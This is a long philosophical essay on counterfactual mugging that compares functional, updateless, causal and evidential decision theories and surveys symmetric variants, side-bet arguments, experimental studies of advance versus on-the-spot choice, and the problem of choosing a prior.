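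But Gauthier's test can make a threat useless, because a rival who can predict that you won't retaliate once the threat has failed won't be deterred by it. A country that follows the test gives up a plan that loses 15 units for one that loses 100. Judged in advance, the commitment in every row of the table is worth making, and an updateless chooser sees no reason to keep some of them and break the others.

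### What functional decision theory recommends

In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, you consider an act by treating your decision procedure as a mathematical function and asking what would happen if it gave a different output. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048 because both displays depend on the same sum, even though neither calculator affects the other. Similarly, your act and a good predictor's forecast both depend on what your procedure outputs. Mere correlation doesn't establish this kind of dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one here wouldn't have changed the colour of the other.

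This account of dependence is separate from the question of updating. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give, the agent doesn't conditionalize on what it observes. The observation only determines which output it is choosing. Someone who sees a full transparent box chooses the output for "I see a full box", and still counts the possibility of seeing an empty one. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that you would take both boxes if you saw that the large one was empty. If your output for a full box is to take only that box, your expected gain is

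0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If it is to take both, your expected gain is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So you leave the $1,000 behind, even though you can see the million.

If you apply the formula to Omega, you choose the output for "Omega tells me tails and asks for $100". Heads keeps its weight of one half, so paying has an expected value of $4,950. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that agent also pays.

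You could keep functional decision theory's account of dependence and still update on what you observe. If you held fixed everything you had observed, you would refuse to pay either the driver or Omega. If you held fixed only the observations that don't depend on your procedure's output, you would pay the driver but still refuse Omega, because the coin lands the same way for payers and refusers. So functional decision theory recommends paying Omega only if you don't update, and it also needs its account of dependence to link your payment to the prize.

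MacAskill (2019) attacks that link in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, pointing out that a predictor may never consider your decision procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, for example, the predictor might look only at where you come from. If Omega works like this, its prediction wouldn't change if your procedure gave a different output, so a functional reasoner would keep the $100. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure something is running. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It could be computing something different, or its makers could use the sign in the opposite way, and the machinery doesn't determine which.

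Another objection is that supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically impossible, like 6,288 + 1,048 coming to 7,337. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians reason from false suppositions in order to reach a contradiction, for example when they prove that there is no largest prime. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if we reasoned like this about Omega, we could conclude both that paying would bring you the $10,000 and that it wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of such suppositions, but reply that people manage well enough in practice when they think about how others will predict them.

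Some defenders add that causal decision theory has the same problem, since applying it means supposing an act other than the one your procedure actually produces. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) answers that a causal reasoner needn't hold the world's initial conditions fixed, and so never has to imagine that those conditions determine one act while the agent performs another. Even on the common view that keeps the past fixed, the supposition requires only a small violation of the laws of nature, which is easier to make sense of than a violation of arithmetic.

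The case for paying Omega doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski says that updateless decision theory doesn't require supposing anything impossible in simple problems with one player. You can list the ways things might go and compare policies using the prior probabilities, as in the table at the start of this report.

### Acting as if you had committed yourself

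Everyone agrees that, given the chance before the toss, you should commit to paying Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Commitments take foresight and can cost money, and you often don't know in advance which ones you will need. If you do what you would ideally have committed to doing, you get the same benefits without having to plan ahead or pay for a commitment.

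But you didn't commit to paying Omega. A commitment is valuable because it changes what a predictor will expect, and your payment on tails comes too late to do that. We don't usually think people must act on commitments they wish they had made. You might wish you had insured your bicycle before someone stole it, but you don't now owe the insurer a premium.

In Newcomb's problem, a defender has a good answer to this. If you act like someone who had committed to taking one box, you will almost certainly find the million there, so you were in effect committed all along. With Omega, the same answer counts against paying. You already know that the coin landed tails, so if you refuse, you learn that you were never committed and you are $100 better off.

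In a related argument, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an evidential reasoner would pay a lot to avoid learning how the coin landed. This conflicts with a common principle in economics, that a rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Suppose that Omega asks for the $100 while the coin is still covered, and will return it if the coin landed heads. An evidential reasoner hands over the money and expects to gain $4,950. If they first learn that the coin landed tails, they refuse, and Omega foresees that too. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, and their own theory avoids the problem because its followers would pay whether or not they had been told.

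Schwarz thinks the commonplace is false, and says the same of I. J. Good's well-known 1967 proof. Everyday cases seem to support him. A bank clerk who doesn't know the combination to the safe is in less danger from robbers than one who does, and nobody would call a clerk irrational for preferring not to know. Knowledge can hurt you when other people treat you differently because you have it, or because of what you would do with it. Omega's offer is an extreme case of this. So an updating agent's wish to stay ignorant doesn't show that it reasons badly once it knows.

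### The sort of person who pays

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the precommitment argument and the information argument are both persuasive because people who follow functional decision theory end up with more of what they want. They think we would all be glad to hear that our daughter followed it, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one we had to hide from our children for their own good.

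Whether payers end up with more money depends on whom you compare them with. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each meet Omega once, with a fair coin. On average, the payers come away with $4,950 more. But among those who saw tails, every refuser has $100 more than every payer. Schwarz makes this point about blackmail and Newcomb's problem. He grants that, across a whole population, selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better than selfish causal reasoners. He thinks a better test is to compare how both do in the same situation, however it came about. On that test, the causal reasoners usually do better. He admits that he can't prove to his opponents that his test is the right one.

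In Schwarz's own example, an extremely reliable but fallible predictor knows a secret that would ruin you and demands a single payment of $1 to keep it. You are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz says that of course you should pay. A functional reasoner refuses, because a known refuser would probably not have been blackmailed at all. Schwarz asks how this can be relevant, since you *are* being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

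Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence and give figures for a similar case. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, and blackmails only people she expects to pay. Suppose she mistakenly blackmails a refuser 0.09% of the time. Being a refuser then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands, so you should refuse even after she blackmails you. You should pay if her error rate is above one in a thousand.

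A commenter on Schwarz's post answered that if the predictor never errs, a refuser can't receive such a letter, so the case where refusing is ruinous never arises. Schwarz replied that he meant fallible predictors. This defence wouldn't help with Omega anyway, because payers see tails half the time even if Omega never makes a mistake.

MacAskill gives an example in which following the best plan means burning to death. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will go off if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she had predicted you would take the right box, and so had put the bomb in the left. You are the last person alive, and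 nobody will ever predict you again. According to functional decision theory, you should take the left box.

The sum behind this is simple. The plan of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in 10²⁴ times. It is the better plan unless your life is worth more to you than

$100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶,

which is far more money than there is. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must tell you to take the option with the highest payoff when you are certain what each one will bring. If he is right, you should also keep your $100 once you are certain of tails.

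Another commenter noticed that the example depends on what the simulated person saw. If they saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. An updateless chooser who sees the bomb will then take the right box and live. The two views conflict only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

Demski accepts the conflict and defends taking the left box. MacAskill's description begins after you have seen the bomb, but it also includes the predictor's error rate, which involves other ways things could have gone. Demski holds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of predictably putting people into it, and that we should judge people by how well they do across everything that might then happen. This standard is clear, and taking the left box is right under it. But the argument gives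 the person in front of the bomb no new reason to accept the standard. They can agree that almost nobody with their policy burns to death and still object that they are about to burn.

MacAskill's explanation is that we are judging two different things, the disposition and the act. The best disposition to have can sometimes lead you to do the wrong thing, just as excellent habits occasionally lead a chess player to make a losing move. So it can be right to become someone who pays Omega even if paying is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares resist this separation because predictors like Omega reward people for what they would do rather than for their dispositions as such, and what you do is surely up to you. That seems true, but the act that would have earned the prize is paying on tails, when there is no prize to win.

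An agent can also get the benefits of a good disposition in other ways. Schwarz suggests that someone designing a successful agent for a world like ours could make it a causal reasoner with pride, a vengeful streak and some concern for others. Such an agent refuses blackmail because it would rather suffer than give in. Similarly, by an ordinary calculation, a person should pay Omega if the shame of refusing would be worse than losing $100. Counting shame changes the payoffs, so it doesn't solve Nesov's problem, but it may explain why paying seems decent to many people.

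Schwarz adds a case in which even being disposed to follow functional decision theory doesn't benefit you. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist and be miserable. So it tells you to have children. But your existence depended on your father's disposition, not yours, so causal reasoners in your position, who don't have children, have happier lives.

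### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Under causal decision theory, someone who expects to meet predictors and can change how they make decisions should stop using the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this awkward result as a serious flaw because they expect a correct theory of choice to recommend its own use. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational person's choices can be inconsistent over time and don't count this against the theory.

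Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal reasoner who could redesign itself wouldn't become an updateless chooser. Suppose you are a causal reasoner and can redesign yourself on Tuesday. You would make yourself pay any Omega that studies you on Wednesday, because the redesign will cause it to predict that you pay. But if an Omega studied you on Monday, it has already made its prediction, and nothing you do on Tuesday can change it. You would therefore leave yourself free to refuse that Omega, even if it hasn't tossed its coin yet.

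Their own example is an artificial agent that can rewrite itself after a blackmailer has obtained its original program. The blackmailer uses the program to work out whether the agent would pay. The agent would do better if it were the kind that rewrites itself to refuse. But as a causal reasoner, it regards the blackmailer's calculation as independent of anything it does now, and it might even spend money to avoid the rewrite. So causal decision theory recommends replacing itself, but the replacement wouldn't pay every Omega.

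The argument also assumes that a theory is wrong if following it has bad results. MacAskill says that if people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would hope that his child followed a different theory. Nobody would take this as evidence against functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair, because a fair problem rewards people only for what they do, not for how they decide. But they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. According to Schwarz, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since your payoff depends partly on what is in a box, which you can't affect.

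### Who is arguing in a circle?

Each of these arguments depends on judging your choice from before the toss, and the person who refuses to pay wants to know why they should judge it that way. In a 2019 online exchange about this question, both participants thought that you should pay Omega, but they disagreed about whether anyone had given a reason that didn't assume the conclusion.

The critic objected that the argument that payers do better on average is circular. It is meant to show that the heads branch should count in your decision even though you know you aren't in it. But the average includes the results in the heads branch, so it is relevant only if that branch already counts.

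The defender replied that refusers also argue in a circle. Refusers say that heads should have no weight because you know it didn't happen, but this follows only if you must use your present credences as weights. Testing each theory by its own standard at the moment of choice doesn't help, because each theory will pass its own test.

The defender thought that payers can escape the circle. We are discussing Omega now, before it has asked us for anything. Our credence in heads for a future toss is one half, so even someone who always updates should now prefer to be a person who will pay. On this view, we do decision theory ahead of time to guide our later choices. If you plan a trip to the shop, it is sensible to go home on learning that it is closed. It would be strange to do so if you had planned to go *even if it was closed*. Someone who plans to pay if the coin lands tails, and then refuses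 because it landed tails, has changed their mind in the same strange way.

The critic granted that we should commit ourselves for future cases. But we can just as well imagine that Omega is asking us now and we have never thought about it before, as Nesov stipulated. Saying that decision theory is for guiding future choices looks like winning the argument by definition. The critic also found the small sum misleading. If Omega asked for your hand instead, and would have saved your life had the coin landed heads, it would be very tempting to keep your hand and say that a commitment you never made is irrelevant.

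The defender partly conceded this, saying that nobody starts out as a perfect reasoner, so a person might refuse a few such offers before learning better. The defender added that in a truly isolated case, almost any choice could be reasonable. The critic pointed out that Nesov's problem is such a case, so the defender seemed to be admitting that you may refuse.

The shop example seems to me the best argument for paying, and it doesn't assume that the heads branch still counts after the toss. It shows that refusing isn't a response to new information, because your plan already allowed for tails. But it works best against people who have made a plan. Someone who meets Omega without one has no earlier view to contradict by refusing. The critic eventually based the case for paying on a different problem, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing leaves you worse off in either branch.

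## Testing the answer with symmetric cases, side bets and experiments

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma keeps Omega, the fair coin and the $100, but you can win on either side of the coin. Omega tells you how the coin landed and asks for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Chris Leong and another LessWrong user, Cousin_it, thought of the problem independently.

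| What you would do | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who would always pay ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, and someone who would always refuse ends up with nothing. The payer does better either way, so we don't need to average over the branches, and the objection that averages already assume the heads branch counts doesn't apply here.

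The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In this version, the two prisoners are you on heads and you on tails. Refusing saves you $100 on the side that comes up, whatever you would have done on the other, but refusing on both sides leaves you $9,900 worse off than paying on both.

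### Does the symmetric problem support paying in the original?

The argument from this problem to Nesov's has two steps. First, if you judge each act separately and consider only the branch you know you are in, you will refuse on both heads and tails and get nothing, so you should judge whole policies instead. Second, when you judge policies for a fair coin, it is natural to weight heads and tails equally, which means paying Omega in Nesov's problem too.

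A commenter objected to the first step. You can pay in the symmetric problem out of pure self-interest in your own branch. Say you have seen tails. You still don't know whether you will get the $10,000, because that depends on what you would have done on heads. You would have faced the same question there and thought about it in the same way, so paying now is strong evidence that you would have paid then. Suppose your credence that you would have paid on heads is 0.99 given that you pay now, and 0.01 given that you refuse. Paying is then worth

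0.99 × $10,000 − $100 = $9,800,

and refusing is worth 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. An evidential reasoner who has fully updated on tails will therefore pay. The same reasoner refuses in Nesov's problem, where there is no prize on tails for the payment to be evidence of.

The problem's defender first answered that you observe different things on the two sides, so your choices needn't match. The commenter compared this to a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one in a green room and the other in a blue one. Nobody would expect the color to make one twin cooperate and the other betray. I find this convincing, since the word "tails" gives you no more reason to pay than the word "heads" does.

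The defender came to agree, and suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads so that the two questions are no longer symmetric. This doesn't seem to help much. An evidential reasoner who sees tails should pay the $200 if doing so raises their credence that they would have paid on heads by more than two percentage points. It surely would, because almost anyone willing to pay $200 for this reason would also pay $100.

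A better repair is to tell you what you would have done. Suppose that on either side, before you choose, a reliable brain scan shows whether you would have paid on the other. Paying then gives you no new evidence, so an evidential reasoner refuses whatever the scan shows. Because they refuse on both sides, the scan always shows a refusal and they always end up with nothing, while someone who always pays still gets $9,900. This version does count against evidential reasoners who update, but they already faced the same difficulty with the transparent box. There, they take the extra $1,000 if they see that the large box is full, so they rarely find it full.

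Causal reasoners refuse in every version, because Omega has already made its prediction. They end up poorer whichever result occurs, but they already knew that they tend to end up with less money in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz counts the advice to cooperate with a twin among functional decision theory's "insane recommendations", so the symmetric problem is unlikely to change his mind.

The second step is no more secure. In the symmetric problem, the policy of paying leaves you better off on tails than the policy of refusing, while in Nesov's problem it leaves you worse off. Gauthier's later test depends on this difference, so by that test you should pay in the symmetric problem and refuse in Nesov's. The defender had looked for a position between ignoring the other branch and giving it full weight, but found only what looked like an unprincipled exception. Gauthier was thinking about threats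 and promises when he proposed his test, so he didn't invent it to get around this case. The defender conceded that you can pay in the symmetric problem without being committed to paying in Nesov's.

Another commenter sketched a different compromise, in which branches you have ruled out keep some weight, but less than the branch you are in. With Nesov's stakes, even a small weight on the heads branch could favor paying. If that branch had 2% of the weight of the tails branch, the gain would count for 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, which is more than the $100 you would lose.

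The symmetric problem does rule out one reason for refusing. What someone would have done on heads decides whether they get $10,000 on tails, so they can't argue that it stops mattering once the coin has landed tails. To refuse in Nesov's problem, they need the narrower claim that money they would have received on heads doesn't count, which the symmetric problem doesn't refute.

### A million dollars of damage

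Leong later revised the problem in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* because he thought the original was less helpful in explaining the point than he had hoped. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you all this, including how the coin landed, and asks for $1. Once you have decided, it opens the envelope. If Omega predicted that you wouldn't have paid, it does you $1 million worth of damage.

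A payer loses $1 on either result, and a refuser loses $1 million. Leong argues against consequentialism in a technical sense used in decision theory, which means that once you have observed something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you observed something else.

One reader remained unconvinced, arguing that their other self didn't exist and so Omega had nobody to punish. This misreads the problem, because Omega punishes the real person in the real branch, based on what that person would have done in the other. As others pointed out, someone who announces that they would refuse in both branches has given Omega the information it needs.

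Another reader pointed out that Omega is now making a threat instead of offering a prize. Some people think you should resist threats because giving in encourages more of them. Leong replied that you can assume nobody will find out and Omega will never do this again. I still think the prize version is the cleaner test, since a reader who refuses to pay the $1 may just dislike extortion.

### Betting on the coin beforehand

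The same online discussion produced another argument for paying. Suppose that before the toss, you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds. A refuser bets X dollars on heads, and so ends up with X on heads and −X on tails. (If X is negative, this is really a bet on tails.) Whatever X is, a payer can bet $5,050 less on heads than the refuser does. The payer's results are then

heads: $10,000 + (X − $5,050) = X + $4,950

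tails: −$100 − (X − $5,050) = −X + $4,950.

The payer ends up $4,950 ahead of the refuser whether the coin lands heads or tails. In the simplest case, the refuser doesn't bet and the payer bets $5,050 on tails, so the payer gains $4,950 either way.

A refuser can't do the same to a payer, because being ahead in both outcomes would require a higher total across the two. A bet at even odds wins as much in one outcome as it loses in the other, so the totals stay at $9,900 for the payer and $0 for the refuser.

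The guaranteed $4,950 equals the average payoff you would expect before the toss, because an even bet on a fair coin lets you move money from one result to the other, dollar for dollar. If Omega offered only $90 on heads, a payer could bet $95 on tails and would end up with −$5 on either result, which is again the average expected before the toss. The argument therefore supports paying in exactly the cases where the calculation with the prior does. It adds something for a person who distrusts averages because only one result will be real, since with the bet available the payer does better whichever result that is.

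The obvious objection is that Nesov's agent hears about the deal only after the toss, so they had no chance to place a bet. If they had known early enough to bet, they could have committed themselves to paying without a bet. Now that the result is known, nobody will sell them an even bet on the coin.

Having made the bet also gives you no reason to pay. Suppose you bet $5,050 on tails and won, and Omega now asks for its $100. If you pay, you keep $4,950 of your winnings, and if you refuse, you keep all $5,050, so paying still costs you $100, just as it did without the bet. The bet does make it riskier to be someone who will refuse at that point, because if the coin had landed heads, you would have lost $5,050 and Omega, having foreseen your refusal, would have given you nothing.

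A side bet also works only with things you can move between branches, such as money. In the version where Omega asks for your hand and would have saved your life on heads, no bookmaker can transfer part of that saved life to the tails branch. Someone who finds this version harder than the one with money can't use a side bet to make it easier.

### Choosing in advance and choosing on the spot

Experimenters have no predictor like Omega, but they can compare what people choose in advance with what they choose once they know how a lottery has turned out. Much of this work starts from the common ratio effect, a pattern in choices between gambles that conflicts with expected utility theory. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, asked 377 people, mostly students, to make hypothetical choices of this kind. About 54% preferred a 75% chance of £30 to £18 for certain. But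 88% of the same people preferred a 15% chance of £30 to a 20% chance of £18.

The second question differs from the first only in that all the chances are a fifth as large. Dividing by five shouldn't change which option is better, by the same algebra that makes the probability of a situation cancel. For many people it does, so their choice can depend on when they make it. Suppose they have a one in five chance of getting through to a choice between the £18 and the gamble. Beforehand, they face a 20% chance of £18 or a 15% chance of £30, and may plan to gamble. Once through, they face a certain £18 or a 75% chance of £30, and may prefer to take the £18.

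Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, split the reasoning that connects such choices into four principles and tested each with real money. Each participant did only one task. If people do several tasks and the experimenter pays for one at random, each task becomes part of a larger gamble, and the experimenter has to assume something about how people treat the parts, which is what the experiment is meant to test. The results violated timing independence, the principle that choosing before or after a chance event makes no difference if your options are otherwise the same. Most existing theories of choice over time include this principle.

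The 2005 experiment tested another principle, separability, which is much closer to the dispute about Omega. It requires people to compare only what can still happen, ignoring how they got there and what is no longer possible. The choice was between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group of 48 people made this choice straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares, six of which would end the task with nothing. A third group first had to pick six of eight squares, only one of which would end it. Both groups had a one in four chance of reaching the choice.

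| Before the choice | People who reached it | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 56% |
| Picked one square | 50 | 48% |
| Picked six squares | 46 | 52% |

The economist Mark Machina had suggested that people whose preferences show the common ratio effect may go on evaluating their options by the prospects they had at the outset, including the risks they have already survived. In this experiment, those prospects were a 25% chance of £8 and a 20% chance of £14, so if people did this, the survivors should have gambled more often than people who went straight to the choice. They gambled slightly less often, and the differences weren't statistically significant. When Cubitt and colleagues asked people to explain their choice, only 4 of the 144 mentioned the past.

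With around fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. But earlier studies had also found little evidence against separability. One of them, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001), did report results for gambles in several stages that conflicted with orthodox theory in other ways.

The experiment shows that people ignore past branches when nothing in those branches depended on their choice. Someone who lost at the squares got nothing, whatever they would have chosen if they had survived, because no predictor was there to reward them. The case is therefore like the raffle, and we can't conclude from it that most people would refuse to pay Omega.

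### Paying less to decide early

Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, measured how much people like choosing in advance. Forty students at York bid in auctions for the right to play different versions of the same gamble. One set of gambles gave a 70% chance of nothing, and otherwise a choice between £4 for certain and an 80% chance of £12. Students bid £4.51 on average if they could choose after surviving the first risk, and £3.92 if the gamble was presented as a choice between two simple lotteries. They bid only £2.42 if they had to commit to a choice before the first risk was resolved. The other two sets of gambles showed the same pattern.

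Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may not know what they will want later, or may just like putting off decisions. They add that people can dislike a version of a problem without choosing differently in it. The students may also have judged these gambles poorly, since even the better plan in that set was worth only 0.24 × £12 = £2.88 on average.

### What people say they would do

Games between people come closer to Omega's question, because players often care what others would do. Under the strategy method, participants in effect choose a policy by saying in advance what they would do in each situation that might arise. The experimenter then carries out their answer for the situation that does arise. Under the direct-response method, participants choose an act after seeing what happens.

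*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveys 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. One of the sixteen used a game in which each of three players had a two-thirds chance of winning a sum of money. Some players said before the draw how much they would give to the losers if they won, while others decided after they knew they had won. The gifts were about the same in both groups.

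Punishment was an exception. In all five studies of it, people punished more, or rejected more unfair offers, when they chose on the spot than when they decided in advance. If the direction were random, this would happen once in 32 times. In one experiment by Brandts and Charness, players could pay to punish someone who had sent a misleading message and then treated them badly. 28% chose to punish when deciding in advance, compared with 56% when deciding on the spot. In another study, none of the participants planned a cheap punishment for selfish play, but 42% of those who had just been treated selfishly imposed one.

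This is the opposite of the usual worry about deterrence, since these people retaliated more than others had planned to. But some players relented in another game, where experimenters recommended cooperating until someone defects and then never cooperating again. In that game, 8 of 30 choices differed from the strategy the player had submitted, typically because the player had adopted the recommendation and then cooperated anyway.

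A few studies let people revise their own plans. In one, 63 people decided whether to insure each of seven sums of money they might receive. After they learned which sum they had, only two changed their decision. In another, 12 of 80 people changed how much they would return to a partner, and half of them increased the amount. Brandts and Charness warn that such figures may just mean that people dislike changing their minds. They also call their classification rough and note that publication bias may have affected which comparisons were available. Three of the four clear differences came from games that people played only once, like the one Omega presents, but there were too few studies to be confident of a pattern.

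More recent work hasn't settled when the two methods agree. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method* proposes that the answer depends partly on whether the payoffs in the two versions really match.

### Why experiments can't settle it

Cubitt and colleagues say they are testing whether people treat bygones as bygones, not whether they should. The two questions are easy to confuse because economists often explain behaviour by assuming that people are rational. Hey and Paradiso ask whether timing independence can still be a principle of rationality if the timing of uncertainty affects what people want. I think it can, just as a rule of arithmetic can still be correct when many people get their sums wrong, but a principle that few people accept even after careful thought would need a good defence.

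When people choose differently before and after an event, the difference also doesn't show which choice was the mistake. The punishment results, for example, fit two explanations. Someone who would pay Omega can say that people think more clearly before they are angry or have money at stake, while someone who would refuse can say that people don't understand a situation until they are in it.

A choice that looks different after a lottery is drawn may not be a mistake, since it may be consistent with what the person wanted all along. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues begin with twenty lottery tickets to be divided between two equally deserving households, then compare fairness choices made before and after a lottery is resolved. They find strong support for what they call "time-consistent non-consequentialism", the view that people care about things other than final outcomes, such as whether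 a procedure was fair.

Experiments can still help show whether a person who plans to pay will actually do so, which matters in practice because a plan is worth less to someone who might abandon it. If there is a 15% chance that you would change your mind when asked, and Omega foresees whether you will, planning to pay has an ex ante value of 0.85 × $4,950, or about $4,200.

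## Choosing the prior to reason from

To plan from before the evidence, you have to decide how long before. The choice doesn't matter for Nesov's coin, because your credence in heads was one half on every date until Omega spoke. But most of your opinions have changed over the years, so the best plan can depend on which date you choose.

### The marble in the urn

In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a LessWrong user called MBlume swapped the coin for an urn containing one marble, either red or blue. If the marble is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units, provided it predicts that you would have paid on blue. If r is the prior probability of red, the plan to pay is worth

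r × 1,000 − (1 − r) × 1,000 = 2,000 × r − 1,000,

which is positive only when r is above one half.

Suppose you have spent a good part of your life investigating this marble. Your credence that it is red was 0.3 when you were twenty, 0.6 when you were thirty, and 0.45 this morning. Other people have been running a prediction market on its colour, and Omega shows you a chart of the prices. Then Omega tells you that the marble is blue.

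| When you judge the plan | Credence in red | Value of planning to pay |
|---|---|---|
| At twenty | 0.3 | −400 |
| At thirty | 0.6 | +200 |
| This morning | 0.45 | −100 |
| After Omega's announcement | 0 | −1,000 |

At thirty you would have been glad to bind yourself to pay, but at twenty or this morning you would have been glad not to. You could have reasoned correctly all three times. This difficulty doesn't arise with Nesov's stakes, because his prize is so large that a prior of about 1% is enough to favour paying, and all three of your earlier priors were well above that.

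One reader thought you should obviously use the probability you believe now, since it already accounts for your past estimates and the market. But it also accounts for Omega's announcement, so it gives red a probability of 0 and you refuse. Another commenter replied that MBlume's question was unusual. Normally we ask how likely something is given everything that led us to ask, but here we have to ask how likely red was while ignoring part of what we know, and it is hard to say which part.

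The same commenter pointed out that courts face this question. A judge in a negligence case may have to ask how likely an accident looked beforehand, knowing that it happened, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. But the judge can at least estimate the probability as of a particular date, such as the day the company decided to skip a repair, while you made no earlier decision about Omega that would give you such a date.

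A payer who reasons from this morning's credence should be able to explain why they ignore the last minute's evidence but still rely on the previous twenty years' worth. That credence may seem the natural one to use, since it reflects everything they had learned about the marble except what Omega told them, but they still need a reason to set aside that evidence and no more.

### Going back to the beginning

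Nesov's answer was to reason from your original prior. You work out the best plan for every course the evidence might take, then use what you have seen only to find which part of the plan applies. The plan can prescribe different acts after different evidence, so what you learn between twenty and forty can still change what you do.

For example, suppose that at twenty, with a credence of 0.3 that the marble is red, you are waiting for a laboratory report on it. The report will suggest red with probability 0.7 if the marble is red and 0.2 if it is blue. Your credence that the report will suggest red and the marble is red is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and your credence that it will suggest red and the marble is blue is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The report suggests red, so your credence in red rises to 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.6. Then Omega announces that the marble is blue. Should the plan you made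 at twenty have been to pay in this case?

That depends on what Omega keeps fixed when it makes its prediction. Perhaps, if the marble is red, Omega asks what you would do if you had the same report in your hand and heard the word "blue". Planning to pay after a report like this one is then worth

0.21 × 1,000 − 0.14 × 1,000 = +70,

so you should pay. You get the same verdict from your later credence of 0.6, because the probability of the report cancels, just as the probability of winning the raffle did. Your oldest prior itself recommends using the newer opinion.

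But perhaps Omega works out what would have happened if the marble had been blue all along. The laboratory would then have tested a blue marble, and its report would have hinted at red only 20% of the time. The plan now earns the prize with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and costs you the payment with a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It is worth

0.06 × 1,000 − 0.14 × 1,000 = −80,

so you should refuse. The report makes no difference here, since the 0.2 multiplies both terms and leaves only your original 0.3 against 0.7. MBlume's description fits both versions of Omega. Going back to the beginning therefore doesn't settle which credence should count until someone says more about the predictor.

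A more serious difficulty is that people don't have an original prior. Nesov acknowledged that his method works less well if you have to recover the prior from the branch you are in. If you try to reconstruct the opinion you would have had about the marble, you use the judgement you have today, after hearing that the marble is blue.

One rule in the philosophical literature lets you average the initial credences you think you might have had. If you think 0.3 and 0.6 are equally likely, you use 0.45. This gives you a number, but it depends on your present opinions about your past, so you are no longer really reasoning from before the evidence.

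### Rival predictors

If you reason from a prior early enough that you don't yet know about Omega, other predictors are also possible. One of them, No-mega, complicates the decision by rewarding people who would have refused to pay Omega. Planning to pay is worthwhile only if the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 0.331.

In November 2020, a LessWrong user used such a predictor, No-mega, to argue that updateless choice recommends keeping the $100. Before meeting anyone, you might think Omega and No-mega equally likely. A policy of paying is then worth 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475, while a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. On this argument, you should still refuse after meeting Omega, because ruling out No-mega would be an update, just as ruling out heads would be.

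Nesov replied that the argument proves too much. You could also invent a predictor who gives $50,000 to people who *would* pay Omega, or one who rewards betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma. If you can add predictors freely, you can get any answer to any puzzle. This is a good reason to leave No-mega out of a thought experiment, but it doesn't help much if you actually meet Omega, because in real life you can't stipulate that there are no other predictors.

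Others hoped that the strange predictors would cancel out, because for each one that punishes payers, you can describe an opposite one that rewards them. But the two need not be equally likely, and one sceptic asked how anybody could be sure that the balance would favour Omega.

A better argument is that No-mega is more complicated. A full description of No-mega has to include its reasoning about your dealings with Omega. Many formal priors give less weight to hypotheses that take longer to describe, typically halving the weight for every extra bit. If No-mega takes one bit more than Omega, its share of the probability is one third, which is a hair above the limit, so you should refuse. If it takes two bits more, its share is one fifth and you should pay. The commenter who made this argument imagined a difference of about 100 bits, which would make No-mega negligible. A reply in *Does UDT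 really get counter-factually mugged?* likewise defends paying on the ground that muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. ("UDT" is updateless decision theory.)

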